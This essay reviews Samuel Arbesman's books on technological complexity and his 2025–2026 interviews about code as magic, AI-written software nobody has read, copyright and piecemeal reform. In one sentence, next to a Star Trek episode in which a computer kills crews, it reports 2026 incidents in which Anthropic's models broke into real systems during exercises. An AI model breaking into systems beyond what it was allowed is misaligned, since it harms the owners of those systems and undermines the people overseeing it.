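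The press mostly agreed with Arbesman. RealClearBooks questioned some of the alarm, calling a power failure that had just cost Delta Airlines more than $100 million "almost certainly an aberration". That seems doubtful, given that United had grounded its planes twice the summer before. In the interview that followed, Arbesman said he also saw the same growth of complexity in legal codes and public programmes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a court ruling can settle what an unclear law means but not what a computer program will do.

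Hughey, who teaches at Western Kentucky University, found the book "insightful and cautionary", and put its optimistic outlook down to biological thinking.

In a review for NPR, which appears on KPBS as *Welcome To The Entanglement*, the philosopher Alva Noë agreed that the immediate problem is less that machines are too smart than that people are "not as smart as we think we are". He summarised Arbesman's remedy as intellectual modesty and a deeper appreciation of where the complexity comes from, but questioned whether that was enough.

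Arbesman's closest reply, on Reddit, was about learning from each bug, but that doesn't help the first people a bug harms. His Toyota example contains a better answer, although he didn't present it as one. Experts had suggested that drivers shift into neutral if the car accelerated out of control. Arbesman said this sounds like a "callous Band-Aid", but shifting into neutral disconnects the engine from the wheels whatever has gone wrong in the software, much as the five-second pause interrupted the Flash Crash.

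Noë mentioned medical machines that gave patients lethal doses of radiation. The best known, the Therac-25, did so in the 1980s after its manufacturer left out the hardware interlocks of an earlier model and relied on software instead. The earlier model had some of the same bugs, but its interlocks kept them from hurting anyone.

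## Interviews on code and AI in 2025 and 2026

*The Magic of Code* came out on 10 June 2025. In interviews about the book, Arbesman spent less time on how to cope with machines that nobody understands and more on why people should enjoy them. Two weeks before publication, he said on the podcast Thriving on Overload (2025) that the book was about the "wonders and weirdness" of computing. On 17 June he explained his reasons to Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 304*. He thought people were hostile to computing, worried about it or ignorant of it. He considered these reactions reasonable, but he had grown up with an early Macintosh and the city-building game SimCity, and he remembered the delight they gave him.

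Arbesman kept warning against awe even after he put "magic" in a title in 2025. He had given the same warning in 2016, when he told LaFrance that calling everything magical was an abdication of responsibility. Jim O'Shaughnessy, a former asset manager, interviewed him twice on the podcast Infinite Loops, in *Science, Complexity and Humanistic Computation* on 31 July 2025 and in *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People* on 9 April 2026. In the first interview, Arbesman again said that awe and fear both stop people from asking questions, and he again recommended humility. He wants to revive the kind of wonder that makes people look inside the technology.

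His own example was HyperCard, a Macintosh program for making stacks of linked pages. He first learned to program with it. A child could add a button that beeped, then read and change the short, almost English instructions behind it. On the early web, anyone could similarly open a page's source and copy what they liked. He and Rutt agreed that the source of a modern page is impenetrable. The complexity he described in *Overcomplicated* is therefore also part of why the wonder needs reviving.

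### Code as a spell

Arbesman told Rutt that code has no good analogy in ordinary life. It is text, but unlike the words in a novel, it does something when a computer runs it. People have imagined text like that for thousands of years in stories about spells.

Arbesman compared programming and AI to magic in four ways. In folklore, knowing a creature's true name gives power over it, and a programmer controls a piece of data through the name of the variable that holds it. Some names give too much power, and he warned against global variables, the kind that filled Toyota's code. A programmer who gets a short string of odd symbols exactly right can pull every date out of a huge file, much as Kabbalists rearranged letters to bring a golem to life. Programmers also use websites full of ready-made solutions the way sorcerers used books of spells. Finally, magic often demands a sacrifice, and for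 AI the sacrifice is the mass of writing and pictures that companies have used to train their models.

Comparing code to magic could easily encourage the passivity Arbesman disliked in 2016, since most people in stories don't know how the spells work. He tried to prevent this by stressing that magic takes study, such as seven years at Hogwarts. He also pointed out that ordinary people once had their own spells, such as ones for finding lost cattle, and said that everyone should likewise be able to write software.

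Rutt and Arbesman agreed that most programmers now look at most a layer or two beneath the one they work on. Arbesman thought it an extraordinary achievement that they don't have to go further. Rutt recalled that his companies always needed someone who could debug the output of a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip. He added that even those experts didn't understand the lowest layer, because they knew nothing about the physics that lets a chip produce steady zeros and ones.

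The conversation moved from sacrifice to copyright. Arbesman said that creators need a reason to create, and that later creators need older work to build on. He thought AI companies hadn't considered the matter enough, but that protection lasting seventy years after an author's death was excessive. He said he didn't know the right balance. Rutt would cut copyright to ten years, and expected any honest court to treat training as fair use. Two California judges did find fair use for AI companies later that month, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). But one of them said that such copying will often be illegal, so Arbesman's uncertainty still seems reasonable.

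### Declining to predict

Rutt doubted that large language models alone would lead to general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Arbesman said he was agnostic and bad at prediction. He gave Spencer Greenberg an example of a wrong prediction in Clearer Thinking's *Do facts have an expiration date?* (2025). When his first book came out in 2012, he was relieved to have got it into print because he was certain printed books were about to disappear.

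He was also wary of saying what AI can't do, though in 2016 he had said that the Singularity was many decades away. He told Greenberg that when people list the abilities only humans have, the list is out of date ten minutes later. He compared this to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science can't yet explain, so that God's role shrinks with each discovery.

Instead of making forecasts, Arbesman told both Greenberg and O'Shaughnessy that people should decide what kind of world they want and work backwards from it. But that also requires prediction. Someone who wants AI to help children learn has to judge whether a particular tool will teach them or just do their homework. And it's hard to know what to work on first if general AI might be two years away or forty.

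### Questions from the 1960s

Arbesman told O'Shaughnessy that today's questions about AI are old, including those about work, unintended consequences and alignment (getting an AI system to do what people actually want). He cited *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and the Star Trek episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968).

Both examples are still relevant. Wiener discussed "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. He argued that magic grants exactly what people ask for, whether or not they want it, and he expected learning machines to be dangerous in the same way. Galef's profit-maximising AI poses much the same danger. In the Star Trek episode, a computer takes over the running of a starship, which leaves the captain wondering what his purpose is.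 It then fires on friendly ships during a war game and kills hundreds of people. This is uncomfortably similar to the incidents of 2026 in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during exercises.

The age of a worry doesn't show whether it is justified. People may have been raising a false alarm for sixty years, or Wiener may have seen a problem before anyone could build the machine, and companies may have since built it without solving the problem. Arbesman drew neither conclusion. He complained that Silicon Valley is ignorant of its own history, sometimes proudly, and so keeps starting these discussions from scratch. In the same interview he still gave the belief that AI will kill everyone as an example of abject fear, though he allowed that some concern may be useful. He didn't say how much, or how to tell Wiener's kind of concern from the unhelpful kind.

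### The smartwatch and the infrastructure

In *How is computer code like magic*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman asked whether people are building a world too complex for them to understand, and whether this has already happened. O'Shaughnessy asked what to do about it, and how anyone can reliably look after key infrastructure if it is beyond human comprehension. Arbesman replied that part of the answer was awareness. He said people clearly live in such a world, which Hillis calls the Entanglement, but many of them haven't noticed.

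He illustrated this with a man he remembered from a newspaper article about the first Apple Watch. The man preferred mechanical watches because they were so intricate, whereas a smartwatch was "just a chip". In fact, the smartwatch is far more complex. A simple mechanical watch has somewhat over a hundred parts, while a recent smartwatch chip has billions of transistors, although that count exaggerates the difference a little because many of the transistors sit in identical memory cells. Arbesman blamed the man's mistake on the way technology shields people from what is inside. He said that people who never think about the complexity are blindsided when the technology fails.

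Beyond awareness, Arbesman recommended humility and slow tinkering. Earlier in the interview he said that failures deserve some celebration because they show how a system really works. When a water main broke near Boston, Cambridge was the only place nearby where people didn't have to boil their water, and he learned from this that the city had its own supply. He admitted that the water engineers presumably knew this already. The story is about what a resident didn't know, so it offers little help to the people who maintain the pipes.

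His other example, the crash of Windows computers around the world in July 2024, was better. Airlines stopped flying, and he said that nobody had realised how interconnected everything was. The trigger was a single file from the security company CrowdStrike, which made its software look for a twenty-first input when there were only twenty. About 8.5 million machines went down. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage without anyone understanding the world's computers. If it had sent the file to one customer in a hundred and waited an hour, nearly all the others would have kept working. It has since started releasing such updates in stages. Arbesman's 2016 advice to avoid big, sudden changes supports this approach, and would have been a better answer to O'Shaughnessy than humility was.

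On Clearer Thinking, Arbesman said that AI makes it increasingly clear that people don't fully understand what they build, but that there is a lot between complete understanding and complete ignorance. Greenberg replied that people who deny science exploit this sort of humility by pointing to cases where scientists were wrong and then leaping to a belief with far less evidence behind it. Arbesman answered that people should trust science as a self-correcting process. Greenberg objected that the process sometimes stops working, as it did in psychology, where 40 to 50 per cent of the studies from one period gave a different answer when researchers repeated them. Arbesman pointed out that researchers had since done a lot to fix this, and that he had been wrong to doubt they would.

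The exchange was about science, but the objection applies at least as strongly to technology. Psychologists found the bad studies because outsiders could repeat them. Outsiders usually can't inspect an airline's software or a company's AI model, so when the owner says nobody fully understands it, they can't easily check whether the owner has tried to understand it.

### Piecemeal reform

In April 2026 O'Shaughnessy called the education system horrible and asked about changing it. Arbesman saw plenty of room for improvement but didn't want to start from scratch, because the new system would be at least as complex as the old one and people would probably understand it less well. He borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between utopian engineers, who redesign a whole society to reach a fixed goal and often wreck it on the way, and piecemeal engineers, who try a small change and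 use the result to decide what to do next. Later in the conversation he recommended the piecemeal approach for progress in general.

This fits the story of the German forests, but it's harder to reconcile with what Arbesman says about accretion. The Internal Revenue Service also changed its software one piece at a time, and each piece was presumably sensible when someone added it. Popper's reformers differ because they check the results and undo what failed, while owners of old software seldom dare to undo anything.

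Arbesman's plan for education partly avoids the problem. He would leave existing schools in place and build new kinds of schools to compete with them, perhaps starting with adult education, which is less regulated. Families could then compare the two and choose, which a country couldn't so easily let people do with two tax systems.

### Who gains from AI

O'Shaughnessy also read a prediction from Twitter that AI will divide society by making smart people much smarter and everyone else dumber. Arbesman thought the division would depend on open-mindedness. In his view, people willing to try AI will learn faster whatever their intelligence, while people who decide it has nothing for them will get nothing from it.

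He offered no evidence for this, and two of his own remarks count against it. Immediately afterwards, he said that some of the people most excited by AI seem overwhelmed, busier than ever and frantic. Yet those people are open-minded. And when Greenberg asked on Clearer Thinking whether learning to program was becoming antiquated, Arbesman said not quite, because people who already know how to program get the most out of AI. If so, prior knowledge matters as well as attitude, and an open mind won't be enough to close the gap.

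His concern about the overwhelmed enthusiasts is part of a wider interest in how computers affect their users. He helped write the Resonant Computing Manifesto, whose signatories object that so much technology leaves people drained and want technology that enriches them. He noted that this complaint is old too, and quoted a 1972 newsletter in which a group called the People's Computer Company objected that computers were being used to control people instead of freeing them.

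### Software that nobody has read

Arbesman is most enthusiastic about AI when he talks about people who can't program. He told Greenberg that professional developers build software for large markets because smaller ones don't pay. A family with an unusual routine therefore had to do without a program for it, but can now get one by describing it to an AI. He likes the novelist Robin Sloan's idea that an app can be a home-cooked meal, made for a few people without having to suit anyone else.

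People who build software with AI and never read the code are adding to the stock of technology that nobody understands. Rutt, O'Shaughnessy and Greenberg didn't ask Arbesman about this. Rutt came close by accident when he mentioned on The Jim Rutt Show that he had almost finished a small program with AI without looking at the code, and that it might horrify him when he did. He then went back to discussing the book. Greenberg's question about learning to program might have led to this issue, but Arbesman talked about who can build things fastest.

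Code that an AI wrote and no person has read doesn't fit either of the causes Arbesman gave in 2016 for technology that nobody fully understands. One cause was that the people who understood a system left, as happened with the tax authority's programs. The other was specialization, but specialists at least understand their own part. Nobody has ever understood the unread code. Arbesman reminded Rutt of a principle from a classic textbook that such code doesn't follow: programs are for people to read and only incidentally for machines to run. Somebody could still read the code, so in Galef's terms it is something no one does understand rather than something no one could.

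Programmers also lost track of their code long before AI. Arbesman once wrote code he couldn't follow the next day. Rutt replaced about 500 lines of a game with 30 very clever ones, soon stopped understanding them, and has had no bug reports in about six years. A man who had worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told Arbesman that he often came across large chunks of code with a comment like "Do not touch this. We don't know what it does." Hardly anyone reads the code a compiler produces, yet people rely on it every day.

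The comparison with compilers fails in one respect, because a compiler starts from code that specifies exactly what the program should do, while a request in English leaves a lot unspecified. Suppose a woman asks an AI for an app that reminds her father to take a pill once a day. The AI could set the reminder for eight every morning or for every 24 hours. The two are identical until the clocks go forward in March, when the 24-hour version starts going off at nine. She doesn't know that the AI chose between them.

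Arbesman's usual remedy, learning from bugs, is weaker here. The woman has no idea how the app works, so the bug can't reveal a mistake in her understanding. She tells the AI that the reminder is late, the AI changes something, and she understands the app no better.

This may not matter much with one user and one pill, but it matters more for large programs that many people depend on. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The original had about 535,000 lines. Reading them at ten seconds a line, forty hours a week, would take about 37 weeks. Engineers can check a translated program against the original, which they can't do with a wholly new program of that size.

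Making code easier to rewrite could also slow accretion, because starting afresh would be a realistic alternative to adding another patch. But the edge cases would remain, and an old system's code may be the only record of them, so a person or a machine still has to read it.

AI may also help with that. Arbesman told O'Shaughnessy about Don Swanson, an information scientist who realised in the 1980s that one paper might show that A leads to B and another that B leads to C, without anyone having read both. Swanson searched medical databases for such pairs. He found papers showing that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others showing that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have thick blood. He suggested fish oil as a treatment. A language model could similarly search a company's old code for everything that relies on the part nobody dares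 to touch. Engineers could then switch that part off in a copy of the system to check whether the model had missed anything.
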